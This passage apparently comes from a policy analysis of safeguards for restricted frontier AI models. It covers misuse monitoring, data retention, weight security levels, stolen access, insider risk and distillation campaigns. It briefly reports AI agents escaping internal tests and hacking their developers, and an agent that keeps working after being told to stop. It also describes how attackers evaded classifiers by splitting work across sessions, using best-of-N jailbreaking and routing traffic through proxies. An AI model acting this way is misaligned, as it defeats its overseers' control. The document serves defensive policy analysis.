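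Tracing a customer is more useful against hacking than against biological attacks. If investigators identify an attacker early in a series of break-ins, the developer can cut off the account and warn the remaining targets. Identifying someone after they have released a contagious pathogen could help convict them, but it would not contain the outbreak. Developers should therefore not rely much on the threat of punishment for the most dangerous biological work, and should want to know who supervises the laboratory before granting access.

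## Monitoring how the model is used

A verified customer can still misuse a model, and so can someone who steals their account. Classifiers stop some of this, but they mostly check one exchange at a time. *Monitoring* means looking for patterns across many sessions and accounts, which is possible only if someone stores the prompts and answers for a while. In 2026, a dispute arose between Anthropic and some of its largest customers over this storage, called *data retention*.

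### Linking sessions and accounts

In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across requests. A single odd prompt is weak evidence of an attack, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for hundreds of near-identical prompts from the same account.

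In other cases every request looks harmless. Anthropic describes an Iranian malware developer who used free accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less effective when the developer split the work into ordinary web-development tasks across later, smaller sessions. A China-based studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed that the studio was charging people who thought they were talking to humans.

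Stolen credentials cause a similar problem, because each of a thief's requests can look normal on its own. A change in behaviour can reveal the theft, such as when an accounting firm's key is suddenly used to scan foreign networks at night. Misconduct by the model itself may also be noticeable only over a longer period. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that keeps working after the user has told it to stop.

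### From a log to a ban

For business customers using its strongest models, Anthropic's process under the rule it introduced in June 2026 was roughly this:

1. Anthropic or its cloud partner stores every prompt and answer for 30 days.
2. Automated systems search the stored material and flag signs of serious misuse.
3. A member of a small group of approved reviewers may read the flagged material. The system records each access in a log that reviewers cannot change.
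4. Investigators look for related accounts and, where the evidence allows, work out who is behind them.
5. Anthropic bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and sometimes informs governments and other companies.

The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. An investigation can also start from outside information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools.

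The case of the chikungunya grant application shows what the later steps add. A classifier had already blocked the requests in May, so a developer with only a filter might have done nothing more. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform got past the regional blocks by sending its traffic through American computers. It also hid what its users were asking by using a service with *zero data retention*, meaning that the developer does not keep prompts or answers after processing them.

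Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The bans interrupted the platform, but its operator was back within days, and its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. The operator's quick return is a good reason to combine monitoring with identity checks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Monitoring has the same problem with false alarms as the classifiers do, because malicious accounts are probably rare too. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The detector produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

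Now suppose the developer runs the same detector on 10,000 verified accounts, of which 10 are malicious. It produces 9 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so about 47% of the flags are correct. This share is higher than in the first group because we assume that one verified account in 1,000 is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 in the first group. Verified accounts could have the higher rate if serious attackers concentrate on getting into the programme with the strongest abilities.

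Verification does not by itself make flags more reliable. If better identity checks left only one malicious account among the 10,000, the share of correct flags would fall back to about 8%, though the result would still be better because there would be fewer attackers. Verified security professionals might also set off more false alarms, since their legitimate work looks like hacking. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them instead of 0.1%, only about 8% of flags would be correct, even with ten malicious accounts.

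A developer that suspended every flagged account in the first group would cut off about 11 innocent customers for each attacker. It needs a second check, and stored conversations make that check much more useful. If reading them cleared nine-tenths of the false flags and no attackers, 90 of the remaining 190 flags, or about 47%, would be right. A second check with more context can improve the odds that a flag is right as much as a tenfold rise in the share of malicious accounts would. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule, it gave reducing false alarms as one reason for keeping data.

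### The dispute over retention

On 9 June, the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic ended zero data retention for Mythos-class models, including for customers who used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, so the change affected businesses that had negotiated stricter terms. The company promised to use the data only for safety and not to train models on it.

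Many businesses accepted the security argument but still found the models difficult to use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company adding another vendor that holds sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts, and meet internal rules on storing and auditing the data. Some companies work under laws or regulations that limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They wanted their own staff with the right training and clearance to do any human review.

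Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic said it needed to keep data for a "meaningful period of time" but did not argue that this had to be 30 days. A much shorter period might be enough to catch a burst of jailbreak attempts. But someone who spread a project over three months could avoid detection even with 30-day retention, unless an early flag led Anthropic to keep the data for longer.

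On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative, *Private Safety Processing*, which it said would let it look for patterns across interactions without keeping customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's ordinary service for developers keeps logs for up to 30 days by default, so the company was not against retention in general.

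On 1 September, Anthropic announced *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, developed with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, and Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything. Customers can choose the storage, encryption and fully automated review options separately.

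The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Optionally in the customer's own cloud account | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under the customer's keys |
| Who receives flags | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI receives the category and severity |
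| Who can read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was not ready when Anthropic announced it, so Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the public beta began in late November. So for almost three months, some customers could use Fable without Anthropic storing the data it had called necessary in June. Anthropic may have been right that these customers were unlikely to be criminals, but criminals could still have stolen their keys.

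Anthropic published its misuse report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In it, Anthropic wrote that safe access to powerful biological abilities would require "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention". The temporary arrangement did not meet that condition, but Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can, because somebody still keeps the data.

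### When customers review their own flags

At a large bank, misuse would most likely come from a thief, a dishonest employee or an agent that does something destructive. The bank would be the victim, so it has a strong reason to investigate. Its security staff may also judge a flag better than Anthropic could, because they know which employees are running an authorised test and which should never be scanning a network. For this kind of misuse, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could work at least as well as the 30-day rule.

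Monitoring is less reliable if the customer is careless. Help Net Security notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. If most alerts are false, a busy team may stop reading them carefully. A customer might also keep quiet about a real break-in to protect its reputation, which would leave the attacker's other victims without a warning.

Flags go to the customer even when the customer is the wrongdoer. A company secretly developing a cyberweapon would learn that its work had been detected, and could use the alerts to find out which requests to disguise. Anthropic did not say in its September announcement whether it also receives the flags or can suspend a customer that ignores one. One customer quoted in the announcement praised the design for giving it "control of what's done" after a detection. If customers alone decide how to respond, monitoring does little to restrain dishonest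 firms, though it still helps honest ones protect themselves.

Human investigators may also lose the ability to connect activity across customers. An attacker who uses keys stolen from three companies leaves part of the evidence in each company's logs. Anthropic's software might be able to link the parts, but none of the three companies' review teams would see the whole attack.

Anthropic screens applicants. The form on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page asks for information to confirm that an organisation is eligible, and completing it does not guarantee access. A weapons laboratory is therefore unlikely to get access just by signing up, but Anthropic has to rely on this initial check to catch problems that monitoring would otherwise catch later. Businesses that provide Claude to other people are riskier customers. The virologists' platform got access through partners with zero data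 retention, and Anthropic is working to extend Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to some third-party services.

OpenAI's design deals better with a dishonest customer, because OpenAI also receives an alert and can decide whether to act. But the alert contains only a category and a severity rating, so OpenAI cannot tell a real attack from an authorised test. It may have to suspend an account on little evidence or ask the customer for an explanation. A customer can appeal by sharing the relevant logs, but a guilty one could share only the harmless parts. A guilty customer could also refuse to share any, though that would be a reason for more suspicion.

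OpenAI's developer documentation also describes *Safety Retention*, which lets OpenAI withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. But it has to notify the customer in writing first, so a customer who is misusing the model would have time to stop or move elsewhere.

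These systems are also new. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. A reasonable minimum for a model that returns after a halt would be that the developer learns of every serious flag and can suspend the account without the customer's agreement. Private Safety Processing appears to meet this standard, but Anthropic's September announcement does not establish that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does.

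### How long misuse has lasted

Anthropic's misuse report does not systematically record how long each detection took, but it gives the duration of some operations:

- A hacktivist ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month entirely on stolen keys, outlasting the criminal group that used one for about three weeks. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the activity blended in with that of their owners, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.
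- A researcher planned experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals over several weeks and thousands of messages. Classifiers confined the work to weak models, which mostly helped with clerical tasks and data analysis.
- A reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days on behalf of more than a dozen customers. One of them used it to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour.

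These figures are only a rough guide to detection times. Anthropic may have noticed some operations before they ended and kept watching to learn more, and others may have stopped for reasons unrelated to detection.

Detection that takes weeks, as it did in these cases, would not save the first victims of a hacking campaign, though it could reduce the number of later ones. One member of the same criminal group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Biological projects usually take much longer because they involve laboratory work, so detection within a few weeks might come before anyone has made a pathogen. It would still be too late if the model had already supplied the crucial advice.

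Anthropic intervened early in some cases. In June 2026 it banned an account whose operators were building a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, and it found no evidence that they had used the later stages of the system on real targets. It intervened later in other cases, including that of a group in Yemen that split its work on guided rockets and missiles among many sessions to hide its purpose. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that worked without Claude, which it could keep using after a ban.

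The number of bans is a poor measure of how much misuse Anthropic misses. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. Nobody knows how many similar accounts escaped notice, so these figures cannot be used to calculate a detection rate or to support the 90% rate assumed in the example above.

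Outside tips suggest that some operations escape the automated systems, at least for a time. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner mercenary group. It found a Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI shared information about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. The virologists' platform deliberately used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could then see only part of the work, and keeping its logs longer would not have revealed the rest.

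## Leaks of weights and stolen access

Bans and logs work only while people use the model through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Someone who steals a customer's login or access key can use the model until the developer cancels that login or key, but their requests still pass through whatever classifiers and monitoring cover the account. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other computers without these checks and give copies to other people, and the developer cannot cancel their access.

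Stolen weights also contain every suppressed ability. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a thief who stole Fable 5, the public model, would also have Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. A skilled thief could then undo the model's refusal training, as people already do with published weights.

### Five levels of security

The usual scale for the protection of weights comes from the American research organisation RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists. A summary from a company whose chief executive was a co-author, Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The researchers estimated which attackers could use each method, then defined five security levels by the attackers that each level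 should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Which of the top two levels a company needs depends on how much a state wants the weights. Level 4 should be enough against an agency that tries the company's defences as part of its routine spying and moves on when they hold. Level 5 is for an agency that will spend years on the theft or recruit someone inside the company. Even level 5 is no guarantee, since the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes it only as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

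The levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but nobody knows how to convert a level into a yearly chance of theft. RAND's scores for what each kind of attacker can do are rough averages of expert opinion.

Model weights are large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them slows theft. Anthropic uses such a limit as one of more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. If a thief could send out only 1 megabyte per second unnoticed, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, compared with less than six hours at 100 megabytes per second. The limit gives defenders time to react, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

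Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to the weights, so a dishonest or blackmailed engineer should not be able to copy them alone. This control fails if two people collude or if the second person approves requests without checking them.

### Where the leading developers stand

Anthropic and OpenAI are at level 3 or slightly below it, according to security assessments that the Financial Times reported in early December 2026. Mehta (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that their defences may work against criminals but could fail against skilled, government-backed hackers. Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, thinks neither fully meets level 3.

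The ratings are open to question. The newspaper relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the story, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. An outsider without that access could easily miss a good defence or a serious weakness.

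Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, explains that the company designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop such attackers. This fits Rosen's view fairly well, since RAND's level 3 includes insiders.

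The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including hardware security keys, hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that only approved software may run. Anthropic blacked out its caveats about six of the ten. Publishing the caveats could help attackers, but without them the public cannot judge how well the controls work.

Anthropic's scaling policy states that the whole industry would probably need roughly level 4 security once a model can replace the few specialists able to design novel biological or chemical weapons, or once AI dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic recommends this level but does not commit to reaching it alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. Anthropic says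 its models may already provide significant help but do not meet the new, higher threshold.

The policy has no threshold for hacking, although hacking ability led to both halts in 2026. None of the commitments Anthropic announced when Fable returned in July directly concerned theft of the weights. That is a strange omission, because the government had suspended the model over fears that foreign military intelligence might obtain it.

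Reaching a higher security level would slow the companies down. According to Rosen, they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. RAND points out that customers expect constant online access to commercial models, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top level. A government that ordered a halt could also require a particular security level before work resumed, which would at least be more specific than asking for safeguards nobody can bypass.

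### Leaks so far

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model made by the French company Mistral appeared on a public site. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

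Meta and Mistral had both given copies of their models to outsiders, so better security at either company would not have prevented the leaks. Although neither model would count as dangerous today, the leaks are evidence against proposals to license weights to trusted customers unless hardware prevents those customers from copying the file.

No similar theft from a leading developer of closed models seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that none happened. A criminal might sell or publish stolen weights, but an intelligence agency would have strong reason to use them secretly, and the developer might not know of the theft.

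Stolen access is better documented. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model would not be generally available. Members of a private Discord channel that collects information about unreleased models gained access to it the same day, according to a Bloomberg investigation that The Next Web summarised. They seem to have guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the guess relied on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had used the model regularly for two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

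In its August risk report, Anthropic describes what is probably the same incident, though it does not link the two. A few contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key. The key worked for several weeks and gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic found out from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

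Being able to respond in 90 minutes is the main advantage of keeping weights closed. But the contractors had access to the model for two weeks before the response began, and cancelling a key does not delete saved answers. Two weeks would have been enough to find flaws in a lot of software. Anthropic might also have taken longer to notice without the tip, which is a bad sign for its monitoring.

### Insiders and AI agents

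An insider may be able to misuse a model through access they already have. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where paid contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and answers with the models. The contractors' employers had vetted them, but Anthropic had not. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms.

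The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked, so reviewers received no warnings. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. Most of the 1,197 that Sonnet flagged as high risk came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about this gap, but Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered problems of the same kind had become more likely.

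Insiders who can reach the weights are a smaller group but a more serious risk. *Security*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expected them to move the weights into data centres. Insiders also know which controls people ignore. If AI begins to dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic wants developers to be able to show that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use that access to cause a catastrophe.

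In 2026, AI agents breached developers' internal systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaping internal tests and hacking companies. Developers therefore have to guard weights against their own AI agents as well as their staff. An agent that repairs training code may have an engineer's permissions, work through the night and start other agents to help. A rule that two people must approve access fails if an agent can supply one of the approvals. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. In August, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive computing clusters.

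### How small risks add up

Even if each organisation that holds the weights is fairly secure, the combined risk of theft can be large. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief. If five holders each keep a copy for three years, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. For *n* holders, *t* years and a yearly chance *p* for each holder, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

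| Holders | Over 1 year | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |

The 2% figure is invented, and no public record is good enough to support a real estimate. The example is more useful for comparing arrangements than for estimating the actual risk. Reducing the number of holders from five to two would cut the three-year risk by more than half, and so would keeping five holders but ending the restriction after one year.

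The formula assumes that thefts are independent, meaning that a theft from one holder doesn't change the chance of a theft from another. Real holders often use the same chips, cloud software and suppliers, so one unknown flaw might expose all of them at once. If each holder's own risk stayed at 2%, this overlap would make the overall risk lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either every holder loses the weights in a given year or none does, five holders are no riskier than one, and the three-year risk is 6%. But shared weaknesses may well raise each holder's own risk, and so the overall risk, because a flaw that exposes several holders is worth far more to an attacker.

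The formula also assumes every holder is equally secure. If four holders had a yearly risk of 1% and the fifth had a risk of 10%, the three-year risk would be about 35%. Removing the fifth would reduce it to 11%. A regulator should therefore probably spend more effort on the weakest holder than on small improvements everywhere.

A constant yearly risk may be the least realistic assumption. Anthropic expects defence to get harder as AI makes attackers more capable. It also says that closing other routes to a model's abilities makes theft more attractive, because someone who can no longer pass a customer check or collect the model's answers may try to steal the weights. The access controls in a resumption could therefore increase the risk of a leak. If the yearly risk for each of five holders doubled from 2% to 4% and then to 8%, the three-year risk of a leak would be about 51%.

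A theft does less additional harm once an equally capable model is freely available. If open models catch up in hacking after about six months, as the AI Security Institute's estimates suggest, a theft matters mainly during those six months. If each holder has a 2% chance of a theft per year, the chance of at least one theft among five holders in that time is about 5%. Longer periods matter more for biology if a developer expects to withhold those abilities for years.

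### Partners and cloud hosts

Every organisation with access to a restricted model adds employees, contractors and keys that a thief could exploit. Tech Brew (2026) reported that more than 40 organisations had official access to Mythos Preview at its launch. Halving the number of partners might prevent some stolen access but would leave some hospitals, banks or software projects without the tool when attackers obtained something similar.

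These partners use the model through a service, so a careless partner could let outsiders use the model but not take its weights. A cloud company that runs the model in its own data centres, however, must have the weights on its machines. Adding hosts gives the developer more computing power and lets businesses use the model where they already keep their data, but it also adds places from which someone could steal the weights. Anthropic warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing providers, some of which have less mature security than others.

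A developer can add customers much more safely than it can add hosts. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require permission to read the full weights, so a host can put them behind an interface that answers requests but makes the weights hard to copy. A developer resuming a model after a halt could sensibly serve many vetted customers from a few well-protected sites. Customers might have to wait longer or send data abroad, and an outage at one site would affect more of them.

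### What a thief still needs

Someone who steals a model's weights also needs computing power and some skill to use them. This is a reasonable reply to the more alarming accounts of weight theft, but how well it holds depends on the thief.

Running a model costs far less than building one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a leading model in 2024 at less than $5 per million tokens. A thief also has to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

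The reply is most convincing when the thief is an amateur. A model with 2 terabytes of weights would need at least seven chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and few people have that much hardware at home. An amateur is also unlikely to get past level 3 security. But if a more skilled thief published the weights, others could compress them to run on cheaper machines, and amateurs might only have to pay someone for access.

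Criminal groups can rent computing power or use hacked cloud accounts. Their lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic found in its study of misuse that AI has largely closed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. A gang with stolen Mythos weights could also ask the model to help set up the computers it runs on. The gang would probably find the model more useful for hacking, which pays quickly, than for biology, which would still require a laboratory and skilled staff.

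The reply is weakest for states. A major power has data centres and engineers, so it could use stolen weights almost immediately. It might soon build a comparable model anyway, in which case the theft would save it some months. A smaller state with money but no strong AI industry could gain much more. Anthropic says no leading developer can reliably stop state attackers.

An insider who sells the weights may also be able to supply the missing skill. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories. An insider can pass some of it to a buyer in a short conversation, without a large file transfer that might set off an alarm. A rival with enough of this know-how could train its own strong model without the original developer's restrictions.

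## Distillation from restricted models

Distillation means training one model (the *student*) on the answers of another (the *teacher*). Anyone who can use the teacher can collect its answers, so a rival can copy much of what it does without stealing its weights or hiring its engineers. This threatens step 4 of the argument for resuming, because the rival might rebuild a withheld ability from the ordinary answers that the developer still allows.

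### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a company wants a better programming model. It sends the teacher 100,000 coding problems, saves the answers and discards those that don't work. The student then predicts each remaining answer one token at a time, and the company adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. For a problem *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces this quantity:

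−[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability the student gives each token. A token with a probability of 50% adds about 0.7 to the total and one at 1% adds about 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the student would have written something different. The formula uses only the teacher's text and the student's probabilities, so keeping the teacher's weights closed does not prevent distillation.

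Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A teacher model can also write practice tasks for the student model, or grade the student's attempts to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Companies copying a rival's model especially want its *reasoning traces*, the working a model writes out before its final answer, because they contain the steps the answer leaves out.

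### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax, which redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

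The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which is unremarkable for a working programmer. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted over 28.8 million exchanges in a later campaign between 22 April and 5 June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the number of accounts at almost 25,000, which works out to about 26 exchanges per account per day. A usage limit low enough to prevent this would also restrict many paying customers.

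Limits on each account still help somewhat. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. If a limit had held each account to 26 a day, Alibaba would have needed about 115,000 accounts to send the same traffic.

In its September misuse report, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five. The periods differ, so the last column shows a daily average:

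| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax. All the campaigns targeted models available to the general public. Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted customers could use. This is an encouraging sign that customer verification may help prevent distillation, although a company that bought answers from a dishonest Mythos customer would be hard to spot.

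### Proxy networks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so these companies mostly reached it through *proxy networks*. Their operators open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys, then resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one of the account pools Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

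Some networks also save their customers' conversations and sell them, so a company can obtain Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not MiniMax's or any other Chinese company's.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used their own customers as a source of prompts. Both companies, it says, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept copies for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. This exposed customers' private data to a foreign company and made the campaigns harder to detect, because real customers' requests are as varied as any other traffic. In February, Anthropic had described distillation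 as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill.

### Did Fable 5 train Kimi K3?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which states that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". The advisory also names five other companies and concludes that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

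Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Xian left out the three days Fable was available in June before its suspension, but even with those, Moonshot had less than three weeks with Fable before the launch. That rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's training, but a company could plausibly collect several million answers in that time and use them in a final round of fine-tuning.

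Anthropic's report offers little support for the claim. It came out two days after the advisory and describes Moonshot's campaign in detail, but the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Opus models. Z.ai is the only company that Anthropic specifically describes as targeting Fable. Anthropic would have had good reason to publicise the copying of its best public model. The public evidence is weak, though the agencies may have secret evidence, or Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from resellers without Anthropic tracing them.

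Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. These include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but that would not explain how DeepSeek used Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. They also list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for M2, which MiniMax had released in October. The list for another company, StepFun, has no such inconsistency.

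These mistakes look more like careless compilation than invention, since Anthropic separately describes campaigns by five of the six companies. But they are a reason not to rely much on one unsupported sentence about Fable and K3.

### How much distillation contributes

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The Trump administration had made a broader accusation in April, in a memo from Kratsios to federal agencies about "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called that accusation "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). In September, China's commerce ministry said the US allegations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*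 (2026).

Other critics accept that distillation happens but object to how Americans describe it. Shen quotes posts by several AI experts who say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A commentary published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), argues that the term "distillation attack" combines three separate offences (breach of contract, fraudulent accounts and the forwarding of users' data) in an attempt to get Congress to outlaw training on another model's answers. The commentary also criticises the companies' founders, whom its title calls politically stupid. Separating the charges is sensible but doesn't matter much for hazards, because a student model trained on lawfully bought answers would be just as dangerous as one trained on stolen ones.

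Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, raises a more technical doubt. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he describes imitating a teacher as only the start of a long process. The developer still has to generate and filter more data and then do extensive reinforcement learning. Based on timing alone, he thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3 or on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But he expects imitation to help a lot when a model enters a new field where American models are far ahead.

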